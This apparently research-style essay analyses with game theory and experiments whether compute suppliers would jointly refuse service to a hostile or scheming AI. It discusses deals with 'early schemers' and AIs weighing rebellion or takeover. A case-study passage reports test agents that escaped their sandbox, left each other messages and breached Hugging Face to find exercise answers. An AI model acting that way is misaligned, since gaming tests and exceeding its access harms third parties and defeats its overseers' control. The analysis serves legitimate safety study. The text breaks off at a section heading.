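Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals in which humans pay an AI that is secretly working against them. The most promising partner would be an early model that has less than a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting control and would soon be replaced by more capable models. It might reveal security flaws or stop sabotaging research in return for money that a foundation would hold for it. A much more powerful AI might ignore the offer and try to take over. An AI may therefore be most likely to keep its word when it is weak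 and has the least to offer a host.

Training might make a more capable AI easier to satisfy. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A hostile AI with this preference might choose a modest income over a small chance of successful rebellion. In the supplier model, that would lower *q*, the chance that a hostile AI causes a catastrophe, and give suppliers a better reason to serve it. But suppliers would have to trust that this part of the AI's training had worked even though another part had failed.

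Greater ability raises both the danger and the reward, so it doesn't always strengthen the pessimists' case. Suppose *p* is 20 percent and a supplier can lose at most 100. A weak AI might offer a sole server a gain of 10 and, if hostile, have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected loss is 6, so the supplier would serve it alone. A stronger AI might offer 15 but, if hostile, have a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected loss is 18, so the supplier would rather join a general refusal. A still stronger AI might offer 30 and, if hostile, be certain to cause a catastrophe. The expected loss is 20, so the supplier would again serve it alone.

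The temptation to serve the AI returns because a supplier can't lose more than everything it has, while the AI can keep raising its offer. But an AI that can offer enough to outweigh that loss might soon be able to run without its suppliers, and it would then have no need to pay them.

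## What uncertainty about the danger does to cooperation

In the supplier model, both suppliers have so far had the same estimate of *p*, the chance that the AI is hostile, but real suppliers would probably disagree. A cloud firm might have months of its own logs while a chipmaker has only a government briefing, and each would have to guess what the other had seen. Optimists expect alarming evidence to push every supplier towards refusal, even if it looks slightly different to each. Pessimists expect each supplier to keep serving the AI for fear that the others aren't alarmed enough to refuse.

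### When each supplier has its own estimate

Economists study this kind of problem with *global games*, in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) introduced the theory, and Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) explains it with an example about two investors.

Each investor can stay out and get nothing. If both invest, each gets *θ*. If only one invests, that one gets *θ* − 1. Investing is better whatever the other does when *θ* is above 1, and staying out is always better when *θ* is below 0. When *θ* is between 0 and 1, they are in an assurance game, and if both know *θ* exactly, they could end up either both investing or both staying out.

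Now suppose each investor has only an estimate of *θ*, with a small random error. An investor whose estimate is just above 0 should invest only if the other is almost certain to. But the other's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is below 0, the other will stay out. So this investor stays out too. An investor with a slightly higher estimate can predict this and also stays out, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from 1, because investors with estimates above 1 are sure to invest. The two lines of reasoning meet at one half, so investors invest if their estimate is above one half and stay out if it is below.

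Investors with estimates above one half invest and the rest stay out, however small the errors are. Above one half, investing is also risk-dominant, meaning it is the better bet for someone who thinks the other investor is equally likely to invest or stay out. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in two-player games with two choices, players make the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero.

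In the supplier model, mutual refusal becomes an equilibrium when *p* passes 10 percent, but refusal is risk-dominant only above 14 percent. When each supplier has only a private estimate of *p*, refusal therefore begins near 14 percent. To see why, suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of one percentage point around the true value. A supplier whose estimate is below 10 percent serves regardless of what it expects the other to do. A supplier with an estimate of 11 percent needs to be 80 percent sure that the other will refuse, but there is only a 76 percent chance that the other's estimate is above 10 percent, so this supplier serves too.

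This first step rules out refusal for any estimate below about 11.1 percent. Both suppliers can work that out, so the next step rules out refusal below 11.8 percent, then 12.3, then 12.7, and so on towards 14. At 14 percent, a supplier needs to be only 50 percent sure that the other will refuse, and the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own.

Two suppliers that each put *p* at 13 percent would therefore serve the AI, though each would prefer that both refuse. Morris and Shin write that a "grain of doubt" about the other player has large consequences. They note that van Damme linked this to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks.

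Above 14 percent, the theory gives optimists less support than it seems to. The reasoning that works down from higher probabilities has to start from evidence so strong that a supplier would refuse even if the other served. In the simplest supplier model, no evidence is that strong, because a supplier always earns 4 by serving alongside the other. Private estimates then rule out refusal below 14 percent but don't guarantee it above, and mutual service remains stable even if *p* is 90 percent.

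The guarantee returns if a second host makes the AI slightly more dangerous. In the earlier example, a second host raised a hostile AI's chance of causing a catastrophe from 90 to 100 percent. A supplier in that example refuses service regardless of what the other does once *p* passes 40 percent. The reasoning can then start at 40 percent and work down, and it meets the other chain at exactly 14 percent. Suppliers with estimates of 20 percent will refuse because they would refuse at 40 percent, even if the evidence never gets that strong.

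With more suppliers, the border rises quickly. Morris and Shin also consider a large crowd of investors, whose payoff from investing rises steadily with the share of the others who invest. The border is still one half, because each investor should act as if that share were equally likely to be anything from none to all. Refusal is harder, because it may achieve nothing until the last supplier joins. Suppose there are eleven suppliers, and serving earns 4 whenever at least one other also serves. A supplier at the border has one chance in eleven of having the lowest estimate, which is the only case in which all the others refuse. Refusing is the better bet when

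(1/11) × (*qpL* − 10) > (10/11) × 4

which means that the expected loss must be above 50. The border is then at 50 percent instead of 14, and each further supplier adds another 4 points.

### Why a public warning is different

If both suppliers see the same evidence, and each knows that the other has seen it, this chain of doubt never starts. At 12 percent, joint refusal and joint service would both be stable. Public evidence therefore makes refusal possible, though not certain, when *p* is between 10 and 14 percent.

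Suppose two suppliers have each read a report that puts *p* at 12 percent, but each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other hasn't read it and will keep serving. When *p* is 12 percent, each needs to be 67 percent sure that the other will refuse before refusing too. Neither can be more than 60 percent sure, so both serve. If an investigator then read the report aloud to both of them, neither would learn anything new about the AI, but each would learn that the other knew the estimate, and that could be enough for both to refuse. Morris and Shin similarly explain that traders may respond strongly when a central banker states the obvious, because they care about how other traders will respond.

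Public evidence doesn't always favor refusal, however. In the version of the model where a second host adds some danger, both suppliers refuse when their private estimates are about 20 percent. If a 20 percent estimate is public, they could either both refuse or both serve.

The suppliers' choice could even depend on a statement that contains no evidence. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) ran a coordination game with random signals unrelated to the payoffs. Players still used the signals to coordinate when they were public and easy to notice, although private signals weakened the effect. Similarly, a minister who told the public there was no cause for concern might lead suppliers to keep serving the AI, if each expected the others to respond to the statement that way.

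Suppliers' own actions would also create public information. In slides for a 2007 talk, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin list the criticism that public signals such as market prices can bring back multiple equilibria. If one cloud firm announced that it had closed the AI's account, or its share price fell on rumors that it might, every other supplier would see it. The single border at 14 percent is therefore most plausible in the first hours or days, before anyone has announced anything.

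Laboratory evidence also suggests treating the border as approximate. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups that shared information about the payoffs with groups whose members had private information. Private information brought players closer to the theory's prediction, while shared information moved them towards the equilibrium that was better for everyone. But the differences were small, and outsiders could predict the players' choices about equally well in both cases. Players also responded to changes in the payoffs in the direction the theory predicted. For suppliers, this suggests that a public warning could bring the border somewhat below 14 percent, but that raising the stakes might matter as much.

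### How likely the loss has to be

Experiments about climate change come closer to testing shared fear, because everyone risks losing money if the group fails to act. Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If not, they faced a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

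An equal share of the target was €20. The table compares what a student could expect if everyone paid that share with what they could expect if nobody paid anything:

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, the students had no shared problem to solve, as in deadlock. At 50 percent, succeeding paid no more on average than doing nothing. Only the groups facing a 90 percent risk had a clear reason to cooperate, and half of those groups failed.

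Communication may help groups cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar game played at an Australian university. Failure cost each player 90 percent of their remaining money for certain, the same average loss as a 90 percent chance of losing everything. But before the first and sixth rounds, players could propose a target and make a non-binding pledge to contribute an amount. Nine out of ten groups reached the target. The study used different participants in a different country, so communication may not explain the whole improvement.

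*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another experiment of this kind. Communication made cooperative players more willing to persist when their group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on genuine free riders. A single free rider may be all the AI needs to keep getting service.

### Uncertain harm and an uncertain threshold

Suppliers could be uncertain about how much harm the AI will do, or about how much refusal would stop it. The second kind of uncertainty is much worse for cooperation.

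Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the two separately with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1.00 each, and every chip the group bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The students announced proposals and pledges first, then chose how many chips to buy. These were the results:

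| Chips needed | Loss per student | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when the students didn't know the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no visible harm. In 16 of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, the students bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four groups had at most a 20 percent chance, and none of them avoided it.

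When a group of ten students needs exactly 150 chips, an equal share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine each buy 15, the last student saves €6 by buying none but loses €0.75 in small payments and another €15 because the group falls short. So each student does best to buy their share if the others do, as in an assurance game.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1.00, so a selfish student won't buy one even though it is worth €2.00 to the group, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

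When the evidence that an AI is hostile falls short of proof, the resulting uncertainty is closer to uncertainty about the size of the loss. It lowers the expected loss, but if two suppliers agree that *p* is 20 percent, not knowing whether the AI is hostile doesn't in itself make it harder for them to cooperate. In this respect, the experiment supports the optimists.

Uncertainty about the danger supports the pessimists if nobody knows how many suppliers must refuse. Suppose there are ten suppliers and *p* is 20 percent, so the expected loss to each is again 20. If the AI needs only one host, each supplier would rather refuse when all the others do. Now suppose the AI is equally likely to need any number of hosts from one to ten, and pays all its hosts whether or not it has enough. Each additional host then adds a tenth of the expected loss, or 2, however many others are serving. Serving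 earns at least 4, so every supplier serves. Each then expects to lose 16 overall, though each would have lost nothing if all had refused.

In this example, each refusal would reduce the danger a little, and five would halve it. Because the outcome no longer depends entirely on any one supplier's choice, suppliers lose the reason that made refusal worthwhile in the assurance game.

The unknown threshold could also be a date. Suppose a hostile AI will stop needing its suppliers on some day in the next hundred, and they can stop it until then. If its breaking free again means an expected loss of 20 for each supplier, each day of service adds 0.2 to that supplier's expected loss. A supplier that earns 0.3 a day will always choose to serve for one more day, even though that day adds 0.4 to the combined expected loss of two suppliers. If they knew the AI would break free on day 50, they could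 at least agree to stop on day 49.

### How precise a warning has to be

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) worked out how much uncertainty about the threshold cooperation can survive. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one chip reduces the expected loss by €15 divided by *w*. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays, a student will buy the last expensive chip the group needs to be completely safe only if

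15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

so *w* can be no more than about 15.8. If the range is narrower than this, the students are in an assurance game. If it is wider, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The results for five ranges, with ten groups in each, were close to this prediction:

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
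| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group lost. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012 and may come from the same groups, so the three middle rows are the new evidence.

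Students who knew the threshold well mostly pledged what they meant to buy, while those who didn't used their pledges to encourage the others to buy more. A supplier's public promise to refuse might therefore be least reliable when suppliers are most unsure how many refusals they need.

When the danger is larger, full refusal can survive more uncertainty about how many hosts the AI needs. In the example with ten suppliers, suppose *p* rises from 20 to 50 percent. If all the others refuse, a sole server still gains 10, but the expected loss from a catastrophe is now 50. Full refusal can then survive with up to four equally likely values for the number of hosts needed. At 20 percent, just two such values are enough to leave a supplier indifferent between refusing and serving.

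In both of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, the students knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. Suppliers might instead begin in confusion and learn more as investigators traced the AI's copies. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether cooperation can recover in such a case. Their 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of those received an unexpected warning in the sixth round that narrowed the range. This is how many groups contributed at least $120:

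| What players knew about the target | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $84 to $156 from the sixth round | 40% |
| $108 to $132 from the sixth round | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the wide one had no significant effect. With only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. $120 was only the middle of the narrow range, so a group that wanted to be completely safe had to contribute $132, or $22 each. Only 20 percent of the groups with the narrow warning did.

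A reliable list of the machines running a suspect AI would be the equivalent of a narrow warning. It might increase cooperation more than further evidence that the AI is hostile, at least once suppliers think the danger outweighs the profit.

### Larger groups and single defectors

Even when the threshold is known, one person can make a group fail. Among the 200 students in the 2012 experiment who knew that they needed 150 chips, two bought far fewer than they had pledged. They were in different groups, and both groups lost. If each member of a group of ten is 99 percent reliable, the group succeeds about 90 percent of the time, as these 20 groups did. A group of a hundred equally reliable suppliers would succeed only 37 percent of the time.

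Distrust can make large groups do worse still. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked students to choose a number from 1 to 7, and paid them according to their own number and the lowest number anyone in the group chose. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. In every group of 14 to 16 students, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds. When students played in pairs and kept the same partner, most pairs settled on 7.

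These students had no reason to cheat, because each did best by matching the lowest number among the others. They failed because a large group is likely to contain at least one cautious person, and everyone knows it. The supplier model has the same weakest-link structure when one host is enough to keep the AI running. Unlike Van Huyck and colleagues' students, real suppliers could talk to one another, and long-standing business partners are more like the experiment's pairs than its large groups. But cooperation is harder if the AI can use any of hundreds of small data centres.

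### Students' money and suppliers' money

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could lose about €15 if their group failed. Hurlstone and colleagues' participants earned an average of $20.15, including $10 for turning up. None of them risked a job, a company or a life. Larger stakes might make suppliers more careful than students, but would also increase both the fear and the temptation, so it is hard to say which way behavior would change.

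The comparisons between groups are more useful than the success rates. Barrett and Dannenberg changed one rule at a time, and cooperation collapsed where they had calculated it would. The same calculation applies to a cloud firm working out how much its own refusal would reduce the danger. But the 80 percent success rate with a known threshold is weak evidence of how often ten real firms would refuse.

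The students also had advantages that suppliers would lack. They knew the odds, because the experimenters announced them and spun a wheel where everyone could see it. They had the same amount of money, faced the same loss, and knew that any loss would fall on all of them. A data-centre operator might doubt the estimate of *p*, suspect a competitor of exaggerating it, or expect the catastrophe to hit someone else. But a large firm has lawyers, engineers and time to negotiate, if only a few days, and it can pay investigators to reduce the uncertainty that a student had to accept.

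States also differ from the students in having officials who disagree with one another and can be replaced. A government that breaks a promise may lose partners it needs on other matters, whereas the laboratory groups had nothing to lose outside the game.

### Playing at an AI race

Two recent experiments use a game about AI itself, though it concerns building AI rather than serving it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online rather than from a student pool. Pairs of players acted as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a company could take one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Each company earned 1 for the round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its rival earned 0.6.

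The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the company in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two companies split them if they were tied. But the winner risked losing everything it had earned. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

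With an average of nine rounds, two companies that are always safe can expect 50 + 9 = 59 units each. Two that are always unsafe can expect 50 + 18 = 68, multiplied by the chance that the winner avoids a setback. Safety is therefore better for both once the maximum risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, their situation would change with the risk in much the same way as the suppliers' does:

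| Maximum risk | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Deadlock |
| 13% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 52% to 92% | Assurance game |
| Above 92% | Harmony |

Pairs with a maximum risk of 10 percent were thus in deadlock, and those with 60 or 90 percent were in an assurance game. Yet their behavior differed little. Players chose the unsafe option about 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk and about 56 percent at each of the higher ones. They were no safer at 90 percent than at 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that they would be.

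One reason may be that real players could adapt. A player whose rival always plays safe can play unsafe once, gain half a step, and then copy the rival's safe moves until the end, winning the prize with little risk. When players can use such strategies, always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

The players' choices depended more on what had happened so far. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Still, refusal could be fragile if people respond to others' risky choices by taking risks themselves. If one supplier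 restored the AI's account, others might follow even when their estimates of the danger hadn't changed.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the human players had chosen the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, but Pham and colleagues found that models with similar averages could respond quite differently to a rival's moves. Each model's behavior also varied within a narrower range than people's did.

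Some of this behavior may not have been strategic. Pham and colleagues separately tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. In races with three to five companies, adding competitors had no consistent effect across models. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading, but the pattern reversed when its instructions described an executive who liked taking risks. These results make language models a poor substitute for people in predicting what suppliers would do.

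Neither experiment tests fear of a shared danger, because only a winner could suffer a setback, and its rival lost nothing when that happened. A player worried about the danger could avoid it by staying safe and finishing second. A supplier that loses the AI's business to a less cautious rival is still exposed to the danger.

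## What chipmakers and cloud firms have done

Contracts and company accounts can show how much a real supplier earns from an AI, which experiments with students can't. The loss a supplier fears from serving a dangerous AI is harder to observe, though how the supplier responds to an alarming incident may give some idea.

### A rival as landlord

In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, rented all the computing power of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The data centre belonged to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, the maker of Claude's competitor Grok. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

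Each company had something the other needed. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Anthropic was short of chips because it had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at an 80-fold annual rate. Musk's AI business was reportedly using only 11 percent of its own chips' potential. SpaceX was also about to go public, and a large cloud customer would impress investors. The deal gives pessimists some support, since SpaceX took the account despite competition and open hostility. But Anthropic was an ordinary customer looking for more capacity, not one that other providers had refused to serve.

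Musk posted that SpaceX would supply AI companies that took the right steps to benefit humanity, and that it could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Taken at face value, this was a supplier's public promise to refuse a dangerous AI whether or not other suppliers did.

It isn't clear that the contract includes this right. Roytburg noted that the press release left it out. SpaceX described the deal in the filing for its share sale, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity was phased in. The only exit the passage describes requires 90 days' notice from either party, and the passage doesn't mention harm to humanity. The right may still exist, because a filing can summarise a contract without listing every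 clause.

If SpaceX had to give 90 days' notice before cutting off service, a hostile AI could use that time to copy itself elsewhere. SpaceX could break the contract instead, but it might have to pay damages.

A week after the filing, Musk said SpaceX had agreed only to a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* pointed out that the filing doesn't mention the 180-day term. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and might need the chips back if computing became very scarce.

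A supplier that competes with its customer can therefore have its own reasons to refuse. If SpaceX took back the chips and blamed a dangerous AI, it would also hurt a competitor and free up capacity for Grok. Other cloud firms might suspect this was the real motive, so the refusal would be weaker evidence of danger than one from a supplier with nothing to gain. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

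Acting alone, SpaceX might not be able to stop Claude. Roytburg thought Anthropic almost certainly had fallback plans, because leading AI developers don't usually depend on a single data centre.

### What SpaceX would lose by refusing

The rent that this one customer agreed to pay comes to $15 billion a year. That is about 80 percent of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025, which was $18.67 billion according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*.

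To put this into the supplier model, suppose that the sole-server gain is the rent, and that a hostile AI is certain to cause a catastrophe if SpaceX serves it. The table shows how high *p*, the chance that the AI is hostile, would have to be before SpaceX did better to join a general refusal:

| SpaceX's loss in a catastrophe | 90 days' rent at stake ($3.75 billion) | One year's rent ($15 billion) | Three years' rent ($45 billion) |
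|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 19% | 75% | Never |
| $175 billion | 2.1% | 8.6% | 26% |
| $1,750 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The losses are assumptions. The largest is the low end of the valuation SpaceX was seeking in its share sale, so it represents a catastrophe that destroys the company. The middle one is a tenth of that. The smallest is slightly more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue and might represent lawsuits and lost customers after a serious but limited attack.

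Optimists are right if SpaceX fears for its existence, because it would then want to join a general refusal once *p* passed 2.6 percent, even with three years' rent at stake. If it expects only lawsuits, the pessimists are right, since with a year's rent at stake it would gain by serving alone until *p* reached 75 percent. The size of the feared loss matters more here than the size of the contract because it varies more. The loss grows almost ninetyfold between the top and bottom rows, while the rent at stake grows only twelvefold from left to right.

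If a hostile AI had only a one in ten chance of destroying SpaceX, the figures in the bottom row would match those in the middle row.

SpaceX would also have to trust the other suppliers to refuse. Suppose it could lose $175 billion, had a year's rent at stake and put *p* at 12 percent. Its expected loss would be $21 billion, more than the rent. But if it would earn the same rent whether or not others served the AI, it would need to be 71 percent sure they would all refuse before refusing made financial sense.

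The rent probably overstates what SpaceX would lose, because some of it pays for electricity and staff, although the chips are already paid for. Before the filing revealed the price, one analyst told Roytburg the deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. If 70 percent of the actual rent were profit, the 8.6 percent in the middle of the table would fall to 6 percent.

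SpaceX might also find another customer. In May its spare chips had few other users, but Willison later added that Google had bought capacity from xAI too. If a replacement would pay $1 billion a month, refusing Anthropic would cost SpaceX $3 billion a year, and the 8.6 percent would fall to 1.7 percent. When chips are scarce, refusing a customer costs the supplier less, because it can sell the same computing time to someone else. The shortage also makes it harder for a large AI to find a new host.

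If Anthropic agreed that one of its models was dangerous, SpaceX might lose nothing, because Anthropic could shut down that model and keep renting the computers to run its others. SpaceX would risk losing the whole rent only if Anthropic disputed the evidence or had lost control of the account.

Anthropic agreed to this rent when it could also buy computing elsewhere. An AI with no other host might pay more, so the gain from being the only firm to serve it could be larger than any figure in the table, which favors the pessimists' view.

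### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several firms had to deal with AI agents that had escaped their controls. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they found a way online and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the exercises. Between July 11 and 13, they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

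An internal research model carried out most of the attack. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also took part with reduced safeguards. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to pass the test and that the attack was an unintended result.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the breach, and its response grew with the evidence:

| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did |
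|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents were scanning its internal network and leaving one another messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store | Took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, then resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Agents had broken into more of its own systems and held credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym and cut off most network access |
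| July 23–25 | The investigation had identified the research model's role | Shut down the model's family, then stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives |

OpenAI's second pause in cyber testing lasted far longer than its first. The first time, tests resumed two days after OpenAI took the software store offline, and the next day agents began using another flaw to reach the internet. After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model, kept ExploitGym disabled, and did not let even less risky cyber tests resume automatically. On July 29 it found one more version of the model still running and shut that down too.

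This early hesitation to stop resembles the delay that Newman predicted. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. But reluctance to interrupt the research was probably not the only reason for the delay. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. Better information might have changed their decision even if they had valued the test just as much.

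OpenAI's new controls slowed its research but apparently didn't reduce its sales. When it announced the breach, OpenAI (2026) said the controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It had never planned to release the research model, and it reported that its products remained available throughout. The measures it described did not include withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from customers.

Pessimists would expect a firm to stop when it has so little to lose by stopping. OpenAI may also have had a more innocent reason to keep GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, since the research model had done most of the damage and the version customers used still had the safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test. Nobody can tell from this incident whether OpenAI would have shut down its most profitable product on similar evidence.

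### Hosts that never had to choose

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew whose AI was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said it had used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

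Refusing service was easy here because the agents were stealing from Hugging Face and paying it nothing. It gained by removing them regardless of what other firms did, which is harmony in the supplier model. Refusal would be harder if a suspect AI paid its bills and attacked only other companies.

Hugging Face investigated the breach with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to its models to help Hugging Face improve its defences. This suggests that suppliers may distinguish a dangerous AI from the company that made it, at least when the company cooperates. A supplier that does so loses much less by refusing service, because it can reject one system and keep the customer.

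Modal Labs, a New York cloud firm, unknowingly helped the agents. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that a Modal customer had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code. An agent broke into the customer's part of the system and used it to relay attacks on Hugging Face. The agent did not breach Modal's own platform.

The supplier model assumes that each supplier knows it is dealing with a suspect AI and decides what to do. Modal had no such decision to make while the agent was using its machines. The agent had got in through access that a customer had left open by mistake. Modal had never sold the agent computing, so it had no account to close and would not have lost income by cutting the agent off.

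The agents also used accounts on several other services, and public websites for storing text and taking screenshots. An AI may therefore rely on suppliers without having a contract with them, and some may not know they are supplying it. A promise among the largest cloud firms to refuse a suspect AI wouldn't cover all of these suppliers. The public learned about Modal's part only about a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, so other firms could not have responded to that evidence sooner.

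In its account of its initial response, OpenAI doesn't mention any cloud firm or chipmaker withholding service from it. One reason may be that OpenAI acted first. It began containing the agents on July 20 and revealed its involvement the next day. By July 23, it had reported that the research model's family was shut down. A supplier that learned of the danger from the announcement would have had about two days to refuse service, and OpenAI was already shutting the system down during that time.

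The suppliers' inaction is therefore not evidence for the pessimists' view that profit outweighed fear. Optimists also can't cite OpenAI's shutdown of the agents as evidence that suppliers would cooperate, because OpenAI controlled the agents and could stop them without asking a competitor to do the same. An AI whose developer couldn't stop it, or didn't want to, would be a harder test.

Further incidents came to light without causing a general slowdown. In September, *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) reported that a researcher had linked attacks on a government agency and other organisations to a swarm of agents, at least two of them from OpenAI. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, and Musk's company released one too. All these companies were still getting the computing they needed. But these were new products, and a supplier could believe that some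 of a developer's agents were dangerous without thinking it should refuse everything the developer made.

### A letter from more than 100 companies

On August 27, more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning that companies had only a "limited window" to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks that use AI. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) linked the letter to concern about AI models that had escaped their test environments and broken into several organisations.

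The signers included rivals at several points in the supply chain. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle, which all rent out computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). These are some of the firms that would have to act together to deny a large AI the computing it needed.

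The letter gives optimists useful evidence of shared fear. It also made that fear public, which could help the signers coordinate, as a public warning could.

But the letter asked for better defence, not refusal. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), it urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority for their leaders and to fix weaknesses in their own software. It also asked security firms to help, and governments to coordinate communication with industry and provide funds. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) added that AI developers should give their best models to hospitals and infrastructure providers to help them prepare for attacks.

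None of these reported requests would require a cloud firm to cut off a customer. Meeting the request to developers would spread powerful AI more widely. That may be sensible if the main danger is a criminal with an AI tool, because defenders with equally good tools could find the weaknesses first. It would help less if the defenders' own AI were the suspect. It could also make that AI harder to switch off, since hospitals would come to depend on it.

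A cloud firm could also support every request in the letter without losing revenue, and some signers sell the security products or AI services that worried organisations would buy. The letter shows that competing suppliers can agree in public about a danger, but not what they would give up to avoid it.

### Nvidia and the Chinese market

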